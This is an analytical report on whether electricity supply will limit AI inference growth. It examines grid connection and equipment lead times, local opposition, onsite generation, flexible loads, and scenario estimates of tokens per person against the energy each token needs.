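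Crosier and colleagues explain why companies may build few new power plants even when prices are high. They modelled Texas with 55 gigawatts of ordinary demand growing 3% a year and 8 gigawatts of data-centre demand growing by 6 gigawatts a year. Supply would have to grow by about 7.7 gigawatts in the first year to keep prices steady. With no new supply, the wholesale price would double in ten years, from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour. But each new plant lowers the price that every other plant receives. A company that already owns many plants could lose more on those than it earns from a new one, so it may stop building while demand is still growing.

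This effect is weaker for a newcomer with no existing plants to protect. But a newcomer also faces uncertain demand, and cannot recover the cost of a plant if the data centres are never built. The model leaves out transmission limits, so it doesn't show whether power from new plants could reach the data centres.

### From request to power

A grid connection starts with a study. The operator simulates the network with the new load to check that it would remain stable after a fault, then works out which lines and substations need upgrading. New power plants go through similar studies and often wait just as long. Osmonbekov cites Berkeley research showing that American plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to starting operation.

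Regulators are trying to shorten this stage. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six large grid operators to speed up connections for data centres (PYMNTS, *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections*, 2026). PJM responded in November with a plan to study new plants and large customers together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Faster studies would help, but the upgrades would still have to be built.

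If the study calls for a new transmission line, building it takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to a 2025 IEA estimate. A line may cross hundreds of properties and several jurisdictions, and an objection in any of them can delay the whole project.

Transformers, which change the voltage between the lines and the site, take two to three years to obtain on average, according to the IEA. Horton reports that high-voltage ones have recently taken five years or more, because manufacturers make each to order. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030, but manufacturers are wary of expanding too much because they closed factories after the last boom.

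Buyers of gas turbines also face waits of several years. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Its 116-gigawatt backlog would take about five years to clear at the 20 to 24 gigawatts a year the IEA gives for the company. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts in August and lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. At 22 gigawatts a year, that backlog would take just over three years to clear.

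Both companies are expanding, and *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes a smaller Italian maker returning to compete with them. Fewer orders from data centres would not clear the queue, because nearly 60% of turbine orders in 2025 came from outside the United States, where data centres were mostly a minor cause of demand. Of the 54 gigawatts that American buyers ordered, only about 10% was to power data centres directly, although utilities ordered additional turbines partly to serve them.

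| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building the data centre | 1–2 years | IEA |
| Transformers, average | 2–3 years | IEA |
| High-voltage transformers | 5 years or more | Horton |
| Gas turbines | 3–7 years | Penrod; Crosier and colleagues |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years | IEA, 2025 |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years | IEA |

Some of these steps can overlap. A developer facing a seven-year wait for a connection could order its transformers in the fourth year and start building in the fifth, so the project would take seven years instead of twelve. But the developer would have to pay for equipment before it was sure of getting power. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of American data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers want. That is one insurer's estimate, but the lead times make it plausible.

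Because of these lead times, if a plant owner orders a large gas turbine today, the plant will probably open in 2031 or later. Most of the large gas plants that could open by 2030 therefore already have turbines on order.

### Permits and local consent

Local opposition was delaying American data centre projects well before the 2026 elections. The IEA cites a count of 20 projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and sided against development in 40 of them. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

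More than half of the ballot measures on data centres were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of the power of a one-gigawatt campus. Piqua, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts, approved an outright ban. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Piqua's residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.

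State governments could have a much larger effect than these towns. In September, Texas's outgoing governor told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. His successor promised voters a moratorium, to be lifted only once Texas has new legislation covering property rights, air, power and water. Lawmakers could approve it in a session that closes in the middle of 2027. The incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have also promised moratoriums (Mansoor, 2026, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*). Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

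Developers would never have built much of the planned capacity anyway, so that 45% is not a forecast of cancellations. The effect of a pause also depends on what else a project is waiting for. A one-year halt to permits may not delay a site that can't get a grid connection until 2031, but a site with its own turbines that could open next year would lose the whole year. Temporary moratoriums therefore delay the quickest projects most, while permanent bans affect all projects.

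Electricity bills are one of the main reasons for the opposition. Arshad cites a Cornell University study which found that data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth on four American grids in 2025. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that in Georgia, where bills had become an election issue, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996. The commission can slow or refuse new plants if its members think households will have to pay for them.

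Utilities and regulators in 24 states have adopted or proposed rules to make data centres bear more of the risk, according to the IEA. These include deposits, minimum bills for up to 20 years and fees for closing early. Such rules could speed up approval by making it less likely that other customers will pay for a power plant nobody needs. But few states require data centres to cover the full cost.

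### Generating power on site

Developers who don't want to wait for the grid mostly turn to gas. They have plans for more than 100 gigawatts of onsite gas plants worldwide. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of onsite plants and found that construction had not begun on three-quarters of that capacity by February 2026. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be running by 2030. Because onsite plants need spare capacity, these would serve only 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand.

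The spare capacity is necessary because turbines break down and need maintenance. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time. All ten would be available only 60% of the time. With 13 turbines, the site would still be short of power for about 27 hours a year, and with 15, for about half an hour. The IEA estimates that a site needs 30–70% more capacity than its demand to be as reliable as a grid. Even then, a broken gas pipeline could stop every turbine at once, so a site may also need stored fuel.

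Onsite gas is usually more expensive than grid power. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a one-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity, an extra $140 per megawatt-hour adds about $860 million a year. That is about 2% of the $40–50 billion cost of the site and its servers, so a developer may prefer to pay it rather than leave them idle.

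The wait for turbines is a bigger obstacle than their price. Developers can use smaller turbines and engines instead, but Horton reports that the wait for these is also growing as more data centres order them. Some developers use onsite gas only until a grid connection is ready. A site in Tennessee started with more than 400 megawatts of turbines, then reduced that capacity when it got a 150-megawatt grid connection.

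Batteries can cover changes in an AI data centre's power draw that are too fast for any turbine to follow. In one case the IEA cites, part of a training site went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a typical small turbine takes about five minutes to start. Batteries can also cover a few hours of peak demand, but they only store energy that something else has generated. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, up from about 5 gigawatts in 2025, not counting the emergency units that cover short power cuts.

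Solar panels with batteries can also provide energy, and manufacturers can supply both quickly. To average 0.7 gigawatts in a sunny place, a site would need about 2.8 gigawatts of panels and at least 10 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last through a 14-hour night, plus more for cloudy days. Horton thinks this could work for a 100-megawatt data centre but not for a gigawatt campus, which would still need high-voltage transformers. Her objection is weaker for inference than for training, because an operator can serve users from ten separate 100-megawatt sites. Each site would still need land and local consent.

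Nuclear power can add little before 2030. AI companies signed firm contracts for 7.1 gigawatts from existing plants between 2024 and early 2026. Some of these contracts add supply by paying for restarts, upgrades or longer lifetimes, but contracts with plants that would have run anyway only change who gets the power. Companies have also made looser agreements for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, a new type that factories would build in standard units. These agreements have no firm financing yet, and the IEA expects the first such reactors to start only around 2030.

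### Moving to where the power is

Inference can often move to regions with spare power because users don't need to be close to the servers. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, a delay too short to notice when an answer takes seconds to generate. China's "East Data, West Compute" programme puts data centres in western provinces with plentiful energy to serve the crowded east.

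However, large data centres can quickly use up a region's spare power. According to the IEA, many of the gigawatt-scale projects announced in 2025 are larger than all the data centres their host countries have today. Moving abroad also has risks unrelated to electricity, including attacks on data centres in conflict zones. Within the United States, Texas attracted about 100 gigawatts of planned capacity, more than the next two states combined, and is now one of the states most likely to restrict it.

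### Connections that grid operators can interrupt

Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build them for the hours of highest demand. Suppose a region's plants can supply exactly 100 gigawatts, and its demand peaks at 100 but exceeds 90 in only 80 hours a year. The region cannot connect another 10 gigawatts of data centres if they must always have full power. If the data centres agree to cut their use by an average of half during those 80 hours, the region can connect them all without building another plant. They would lose less than 0.5% of their electricity over the year.

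Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University made this calculation for most of the American grid in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They estimated that the grid could take 76 gigawatts of new load if that load gave up 0.25% of its yearly energy, or 126 gigawatts if it gave up 1%. Even the lower figure is well above the 48 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that the IEA expects the United States to add by 2030. But the study looked at whether power plants could meet peak demand and did not model the transmission network. At the example site with two lines, flexibility would help only if local demand was well below 500 megawatts for most of the year.

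Grid operators have started to offer connections that do not guarantee full power at all times. FERC has approved such a service for large customers of SPP, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, predicts in the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that customers who are ready to cut their demand will get power first.

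Forcing customers to accept interruptions is harder. PJM wanted to be able to cut off large customers that had not brought matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

A data centre can cut its grid demand without interrupting inference if it has enough batteries or generators. Otherwise the operator has to delay work or move it. An agent checking old invoices overnight can wait several hours, but someone talking to a chatbot needs a quick reply. In a 2025 field test in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours by slowing jobs that could wait. The test was small, but it suggests that a data centre with a mix of work can cut some of its power use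 without affecting urgent requests.

Moving live requests to another region requires idle machines there. An agent moved mid-task may also lose its KV cache, so the new site would have to process the whole context again. Hot afternoons are especially difficult because air conditioning strains the grid while office workers are using their agents most. A site in another time zone is more likely to have spare capacity.

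Cutting back costs a data center much less than waiting for power. If the owner of a one-gigawatt site writes off its $40–50 billion cost over five years, each hour the site sits completely idle costs about $1 million. Losing 0.5% of the year would cost about $45 million, while waiting a year for power with the servers already installed would cost $8–10 billion.

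## Demand and supply compared in per-person scenarios

Three 2026 comparisons of AI demand with electricity supply differ widely. In the first, American AI data centres could soon supply more than a thousand times as many tokens as the world uses. In the second, a billion people chatting with AI would barely affect the grid, but a billion people using agents would draw about as much power as all of today's data centres. In the third, AI that did half the world's work would need far more new electricity than the power industry can add by 2030.

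### Enough electricity for 225,000 tokens each

Litowitz and colleagues start from supply. They take 326 terawatt-hours, the top of a projected range for American AI electricity use in 2028, and divide it by 0.5 milliwatt-hours per token (500 watt-hours per million tokens). The result is 650 quadrillion tokens a year, or 225,000 a day for each of 8 billion people. That is about 169,000 words per person per day, the length of a novel.

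The paper compares this with its estimate of 125 tokens per person per day in mid-2024 and finds an 1,800-fold margin. That estimate was already old when the paper came out in early 2026. The paper also cites a later analysis that put global use at 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which would cut the margin to between 18- and 180-fold. By mid-2026, average use was probably 45,000 to 120,000 tokens per person per day, which would make the margin two- to fivefold.

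The energy figure is also a problem, because Litowitz and colleagues chose 0.5 milliwatt-hours per output token from a range of 0.1 to 2 that depends on model size. Across that range, the same electricity would supply between 56,000 and 1.1 million tokens per person per day. They also applied the output figure to every token, although most of the tokens in today's totals are input. For coding agents, whose tokens are mostly cached, the blended figure calculated earlier was 0.064 milliwatt-hours per token, about an eighth as much.

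Other corrections reduce the supply. The calculation assigns all the electricity to inference, but according to the paper, training takes 30–40%. The top of the paper's range also looks too high for AI alone, because the IEA's central forecast implies about 330 terawatt-hours for all American data centres in 2028. The bottom of the range, 165 terawatt-hours, fits that forecast better. The table applies these corrections one after another.

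| Cumulative change | Tokens per person per day |
|---|---|
| As published | 225,000 |
| Subtract 35% for training | 145,000 |
| Use 165 terawatt-hours instead of 326 | 73,000 |
| Use the agents' blended energy per token | 570,000 |

The last figure is 5 to 13 times average use in mid-2026. If token use kept growing fourteenfold a year, it would close that gap within a year. If energy per token also fell fourfold a year, roughly the rate implied by Google's token growth, the gap would take one to two years to close. Litowitz and colleagues deliberately held efficiency at its 2024 level and left out data centres in other countries, so their estimate is somewhat conservative, but it does not support a thousandfold surplus.

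The paper's estimate of whether the whole American grid could supply everyone in the world with as many tokens as Meta's employees averaged depends on the energy assumed per token. The country may generate 4,500 terawatt-hours in 2028. At 0.5 milliwatt-hours per token, that would supply 3.1 million tokens per person per day worldwide, less than a sixth of the Meta average. At 0.064 milliwatt-hours, it would supply 24 million, which is more than the Meta average.

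### A billion users

Bahi multiplies the number of tasks a person does in a day by his reference value for each, then scales the result to a billion users.

| One user's day | Wh per day | Average draw for a billion users (GW) | Range (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 chat answers | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.2 |
| 20 chat answers, 3 reasoning answers | 21 | 0.9 | 0.3–5 |
| 30 chat answers, 10 reasoning answers, 5 long documents | 72 | 3 | 1.2–17 |
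| 20 chat answers, 20 images, 2 short videos | 279 | 12 | 1–90 |
| 20 chat answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 | 63 | 25–122 |

The second and last profiles involve similar numbers of requests, 23 and 30, but the last uses about 70 times as much energy. Agent tasks account for more than 99% of the last profile's energy use. That profile would use 550 terawatt-hours a year, which is 97% of the electricity Gartner expects all data centres to use in 2026.

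Ten agent tasks a day is heavy use if each task is as large as Bahi assumes. His figure of 150 watt-hours per task comes from Zeke Hausfather's logs in The Climate Brink, where the average prompt led to 2.9 million tokens. Ten such prompts would take 29 million tokens, more than Meta's daily average per employee. A billion people working this way would process 29 quadrillion tokens a day, nearly 30 times the highest estimate of world use in mid-2026. Hausfather works at a Silicon Valley company and describes himself as an unusually heavy user. He typed about 20 prompts a day, so the profile assumes that a billion people each use agents half as much as he did.

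The size of a task also varies greatly between users. Couch's median session used 41 watt-hours and included five messages he typed, or about 8 watt-hours per message. If each of the ten tasks used 8 watt-hours, the profile would draw 3.7 gigawatts instead of 63. That is probably too low for a billion people like Couch, because a median understates the total. Still, choosing one person's logs over another's changes the result by more than the range Bahi gives.

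Bahi's profiles leave out idle machines and training. If idle machines take 10% of the electricity for inference, as at Google, and training takes 35% of the total, 63 gigawatts becomes about 107. That is almost exactly what the IEA expects all data centres to draw in 2030, and twice the 53 gigawatts it expects for AI-focused ones. But the profiles assume no gains in efficiency. If chips improved by 35% a year, the energy per task would halve in a little over two years, although older machines still in use would delay the full effect. A billion people could then delegate ten tasks a day within the 2030 forecast, if the tasks did not get longer.

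Actual use is much lower so far. OpenAI's agent products had about 35 million weekly users in September 2026. If all of them used agents every day as heavily as in Bahi's last profile, their use would draw 2.2 gigawatts.

### A billion workers

The third comparison starts with the number of tokens needed for a workday-equivalent. It calculates what those tokens would cost and estimates how much of that money pays for electricity, so it doesn't require knowing the energy per token.

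| Step | Central value | Result for one workday-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 12 million | 12 million tokens |
| Price of tokens | $1.40 per million | $16.80 |
| Share of revenue spent on serving them | 60% | $10.10 |
| Electricity's share of that cost | 12% | $1.21 |
| Price of electricity | 6 cents per kWh | 20 kWh |

A worker-equivalent active 250 days a year would use 5 megawatt-hours, and a billion of them would use 5,000 terawatt-hours. That is about 16% of the electricity the world used in 2025, and ten times what all data centres used.

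Each input is very uncertain. The calculation uses token prices from 5 cents to $9 per million. The share of revenue spent on serving tokens ranges from 20% to 120%, and it can exceed 100% because a company can sell tokens below cost. Electricity's share of the cost ranges from 5% to 20%. The number of tokens per workday has the largest effect on the result.

An earlier version of the calculation assumed that each worker used about 140 million tokens per workday, at about $5 per million tokens. Both values appear much too high based on SemiAnalysis's records of its own agents, so the calculation now uses lower ones. With the other inputs unchanged, the earlier values would give 840 kilowatt-hours per worker per workday, 42 times the revised result. At that rate, a billion workers would need more than six times the world's electricity.

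Even after this revision, electricity supply falls far short in the calculation's scenario for 2030, in which AI does as much work as half the world's labour force, or about 1.75 billion worker-equivalents. At 15 million tokens each per workday, they would need about 11,000 terawatt-hours a year. If the power industry raises annual output by 1,000 terawatt-hours in each of four years, the total increase will be 4,000. Even if homes, factories and electric cars took none of that increase, it would cover little more than a third of AI's need. At 10 million tokens per workday, AI would still need about 7,300 terawatt-hours. The new supply would be enough only at about 5.5 million tokens.

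### The same work at a twentieth of the electricity

With Couch's energy factors, the same 12 million tokens take 1.1 kilowatt-hours per workday, compared with 20 from the price-based method. This assumes that 90% of the tokens are cached input, 9% are fresh input and 1% are output, which is close to the mix in agents' logs. The cached input takes 0.42 kilowatt-hours, the fresh input another 0.42 and the output 0.23. The roughly twentyfold gap between the two methods is the largest uncertainty in estimates of AI's electricity demand for a given number of tokens.

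Hausfather's estimate is lower still. At his average of 0.053 milliwatt-hours per token, 12 million tokens would take 0.64 kilowatt-hours, and his full range gives 0.26 to 1.2 kilowatt-hours. He applied three published sets of energy factors to his logs, but they agree partly because one set was Couch's and another, like Couch's, inferred energy from prices.

A calculation from hardware supports the low figures. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion arithmetic operations per token. An Nvidia GB300 chip can perform about 15 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and might achieve 60% of that during prefill, or 4,500 tokens a second. The chip draws about 2,500 watts, including its share of the rack, cooling and other overhead, so each uncached input token takes 0.15 milliwatt-hours. If an output token takes five times as much energy and a cached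 token a tenth as much, the 12 million tokens would take 0.43 kilowatt-hours. Real services run their chips less efficiently, but they would have to use nearly 50 times as much energy to reach 20 kilowatt-hours.

Couch's method, like the price-based method, assumes that energy is proportional to price. Every type of token in his calculation therefore takes the same energy per dollar, 78 watt-hours at the list prices of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The price-based method uses 1,200 watt-hours per dollar. Most of the disagreement comes from this difference in electricity per dollar of token sales, and AI companies' accounts provide a way to test the two figures.

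### Electricity per dollar of revenue

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $11.6 billion in revenue. Computing, including training, therefore took 48% of revenue. The share spent on serving customers must have been lower, and so well below the 60% used in the price-based method.

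Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by Tunguz, puts the cost of computing at $10–15 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's spending would pay for roughly 1.5 to 2.2 gigawatts. If all that capacity ran at full power, the company would have used 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours per dollar of revenue, including training. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, inference alone would have required 6.4 gigawatts, about three times the most Anthropic could have rented.

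OpenAI's figures also rule out such a high ratio, though less decisively. According to Friar's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), as reported by The American Bazaar, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annual revenue rate rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Running at full power, the 2025 capacity would use 16.6 terawatt-hours a year, or about 0.8 kilowatt-hours per dollar of revenue. This includes electricity for training and a very large number of free users, so the electricity used per dollar of paid tokens must be much lower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* concludes that OpenAI's capacity figure is most likely the peak draw of its computing equipment. The average draw would be lower, but cooling and other overhead would add to the total.

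The best available figure for inference alone comes from the same August 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, who said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A megawatt running all year supplies 8,760 megawatt-hours, so each dollar of revenue would take 0.18 kilowatt-hours. Since $50 million was a peak, the average dollar probably took more electricity.

22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, roughly estimated Anthropic's revenue, and its figures give a similar ratio. It assumed 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at 60% utilisation, with half of the output sold at $1.75 per million tokens, which gives $45 billion a year. Energy use is then 0.12–0.19 kilowatt-hours per dollar, or 0.2–0.3 milliwatt-hours per token, depending on whether the unused capacity is counted. The assumptions are an investor's guesses, but the resulting revenue is close to Anthropic's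 annualised second-quarter revenue. In the firm's scenario for newer chips, 7 gigawatts of capacity generate more than $200 billion at $1 per million tokens, and the energy per token falls by about half.

| Basis | Electricity counted | kWh per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Couch's factors and Opus 4.5 prices | Inference | 0.08 |
| 22V Research's assumptions for 2026 | Half of Anthropic's computing | 0.12–0.19 |
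| Patel's peak for Anthropic, August 2026 | Inference | 0.18 |
| Anthropic's accounts, second quarter of 2026 | All computing | 0.3–0.4 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | All computing | 0.8 |
| Price-based method | Inference | 1.2 |

### Where the twentyfold gap comes from

Patel's figures suggest that part of the gap comes from the share of revenue spent on serving. If a megawatt costs $12.5 million a year and earns $50 million, serving takes 25% of revenue instead of 60%, which accounts for a factor of 2.4.

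The 60% share was reasonable for 2025. According to Tunguz, Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024, and its gross margin rose to 40–50% in 2025. The share has changed too quickly for any fixed value to stay accurate, and it can also rise. Sacra reports that Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, mainly because it had rented expensive short-term capacity. In a price-based estimate, the higher rent would show up as higher electricity use.

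Electricity's share of the cost accounts for another factor of nearly 3. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt running all year uses $530,000 worth of electricity, which is about 4% of $12.5 million. The 12% in the price-based method fits a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to build and spends $1.3 billion a year on electricity, which implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The method therefore calculates electricity's share at about 15 cents but converts spending to energy at 6 cents, which overstates the energy about 2.5-fold.

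The price of tokens explains a little more. With 90% of tokens cached, the mix above would cost $1.15 per million at Opus 4.5's list prices, compared with $1.40 in the price-based method. This leaves a factor of about 2.2 between Patel's figure and Couch's:

| Part of the gap | Price-based method | Alternative | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue spent on serving | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Electricity's share of that cost | 12% | 4.2% | 2.9 |
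| Price per million tokens | $1.40 | $1.15 | 1.2 |
| Remaining difference | 0.18 kWh per dollar | 0.08 kWh per dollar | 2.2 |
| **Total** | 20 kWh | 1.1 kWh | **19** |

Couch's factors could be too low by that remaining amount. Patel's megawatts include machines that sit idle at night, and subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than they would at list prices. Each server can also handle fewer users when agent requests are long. Oviedo and colleagues list this and the extra tokens among the reasons agentic queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. However, Patel's ratio overstates electricity use because it assumes that every megawatt runs at full power all year.

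A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours for a workday-equivalent of 12 million tokens. A billion worker-equivalents would use 250 to 750 terawatt-hours a year for inference, instead of 5,000. If AI did half the world's work, it would need about 600 to 1,600 terawatt-hours, well within the 4,000 of new supply. That is still more than the 465 terawatt-hours that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use in 2030, including for training.

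These figures assume that difficult work takes 12 million tokens per workday-equivalent. If it takes 120 million, electricity demand rises tenfold and the half-the-world scenario no longer fits within the supply.

### Six scenarios for 2030

Token use and energy use are both so uncertain that a single forecast would be misleading, so the table uses a few scenarios for 8.2 billion people to show which combinations the power system could serve. An average of 50,000 tokens per person a day is close to estimates for early 2026. The average would be one million if 5% of people used as many tokens as Meta's employees and everyone else used none, and 10 million if half of all people used that many.

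The lower energy figure, 0.1 milliwatt-hours per token, is a little above the estimates for agents with mostly cached input. The higher figure, 1 milliwatt-hour per token, would apply if output and reasoning made up a large share of the tokens. The price-based method gives an estimate of about 1.7 milliwatt-hours per token.

To decide which scenarios fit, the table uses the IEA's central forecast of 53 gigawatts for AI-focused data centres in 2030. If training takes 35% of that, about 35 gigawatts are left for inference.

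| Tokens per person per day | At 0.1 mWh per token | At 1 mWh per token | Highest energy per token that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.7 GW (fits) | 17 GW (fits) | 2 mWh |
| 1 million | 34 GW (just fits) | 342 GW (does not fit) | 0.1 mWh |
| 10 million | 342 GW (does not fit) | 3,417 GW (does not fit) | 0.01 mWh |

In the scenarios where demand exceeds supply, the gap is large. At 342 gigawatts, inference would use about 2.5 times as much electricity as Gartner projects for all data centres in 2030, and Gartner's projection is the highest of the leading ones. At 3,417 gigawatts, inference would use nearly 90% of the electricity that the IEA expects the whole world to use that year.

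Average use could reach the middle row's one million tokens per person long before 2030. That is 8 to 22 times the mid-2026 average, so fourteenfold annual growth would reach it between spring and late summer 2027. The IEA's forecast implies only about 18 gigawatts for inference that year. With that supply, operators could serve a million tokens per person only if the average token used at most about 0.05 milliwatt-hours, slightly less than the figure from logs of today's coding agents.

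Supplying ten million tokens per person would require using only about 0.01 milliwatt-hours per token, a sixth of the figure for those agents. New hardware could plausibly achieve that by 2030. The hardware estimate for a new rack running agents at full load was a little over 0.02 milliwatt-hours per token, and four years of chip improvements at 35% a year would cut that to about 0.006. But the average in 2030 will also include older machines, idle capacity and any larger models people are using by then.

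## Which constraint binds first

To serve more tokens, an operator needs chips, powered buildings to put them in, money to pay for both, and customers. One of these is the binding constraint if one more unit of it would raise the number of tokens served while more of the others would not. Leaving money aside:

tokens served = the smallest of (chips × tokens per chip), (energy × tokens per watt-hour) and (tokens wanted)

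Suppose an operator has enough chips to process 100 billion tokens a day and enough power for 80 billion, while its customers want 120 billion. It can serve only 80 billion, so power is the binding constraint. More chips would not raise output, but 25% more power would raise it to 100 billion, at which point chips would become the constraint. Money is the constraint when chips and powered buildings are both for sale but the operator can't afford them.

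Operators can partly substitute one input for another, so the test rarely gives such a clear answer. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports a suggestion by the research firm BloombergNEF that companies short of sites could replace older chips with more efficient ones. If new chips process 2.4 times as many tokens per watt, shifting a tenth of the power to them in a building with none to spare would raise its output by 14%. In a building with spare power, the old chips could all keep running, and adding the same new chips would raise output by 24%.

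A delay lowers output without capping it. If AI capacity grows by 50% a year and every project opens a year late, capacity at any date is a third lower than planned, but it still grows by 50% a year.

### Electricity's share of the cost

By Dylan Patel's figures, electricity is about a tenth of the cost of inference when power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 4% when it costs 6 cents. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of inference by about a tenth, or less where power is cheap.

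An operator with chips and customers could easily afford to run on onsite gas at $200 per megawatt-hour. A megawatt would cost about $1.75 million a year, or 3.5% of Anthropic's peak revenue per megawatt. Electricity therefore limits AI mainly when an operator cannot get it soon enough or at all. Chips, by contrast, make up most of the cost of inference but do not limit its physical supply if anyone willing to pay can buy more.

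The argument that electricity will be the first limit has three premises:

1. The number of tokens people want grows faster than the capacity to serve them.
2. Efficiency gains do not close the gap.
3. Powered sites grow more slowly than the supply of chips.

Only the premise about powered sites is specific to electricity. The other two would be just as true if chips were the scarce input.

### Whether demand outgrows capacity

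Epoch AI's capacity model, published in May 2026, is the most detailed estimate of how much AI inference the world's chips could serve. It covers 48,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6. For each batch of requests, Epoch AI calculated the time needed to do the arithmetic and the time needed to move data in and out of memory. Chips can do both at once, so the slower process determines the speed.

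When a batch has few users, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding users raises output with little added delay. With 8,000 input tokens per user, the arithmetic becomes the slower step above about 870 users per rack, and extra users only make everyone wait longer. With 25,000 input tokens per user, that threshold falls to about 130 users per rack.

Epoch AI then adjusted the model to match 111 benchmark runs. The model fit best when racks achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This lowered the estimate for the shorter requests from 640,000 output tokens per second per rack to 400,000. Across all the racks, the adjusted model gives between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the input.

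Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while Google's and the world's token totals have both been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI used its estimate for software engineers, 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, as the level of demand. If both growth rates continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9-fold a year. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake capacity.

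| Input tokens per request | Capacity (output tokens per second) | If demand starts at 200 million | If demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already exceeded |

The bottom row probably exaggerates the shortage. If demand starts at 13 million, the lower figure corrected to match agents' logs, it would take more than three years to exceed even the smallest capacity figure. But the estimate covers only engineers.

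The growth rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because they measure consumption at changing prices. Epoch AI wanted to know how fast demand for a model of fixed size grows at a fixed price, but nobody has measured this.

There also seems to have been a lot of spare capacity on paper. In early 2026, the world processed about 5 billion input and output tokens per second. The Blackwell racks alone could have processed between 65 and 180 billion, depending on the length of requests. Training, spare capacity for busy hours, and commercial models larger than Kimi K2.6 explain part of the difference. Epoch AI counted the racks Nvidia had sold, some of which may not have been running yet, so any chips waiting for power would widen the gap.

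Providers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). A cloud company has some incentive to tell investors this, but Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have also restricted use by customers who wanted more.

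### Whether efficiency closes the gap

If token demand grows tenfold a year and electricity for AI grows by 50%, as it did at AI-focused data centres in 2025, tokens per watt-hour must rise 6.7-fold a year to keep up. That is within the four- to ninefold range implied by recent growth in tokens and electricity, so efficiency gains could come close to closing the gap, at least for a while.

Epoch AI's capacity model leaves out much of this improvement because it assumes the same AI model throughout, so it includes better chips but not the replacement of large models with smaller ones. Microsoft (2026) gave examples of such savings on its July earnings call. A new voice model cut the cost of the chips behind one business product by 89%, and an image model cut chip costs in PowerPoint by up to 84%. At constant chip prices, the same chips could serve about nine times as many requests for the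 business product and up to about six times as many for PowerPoint. Microsoft had also quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant on existing machines since January.

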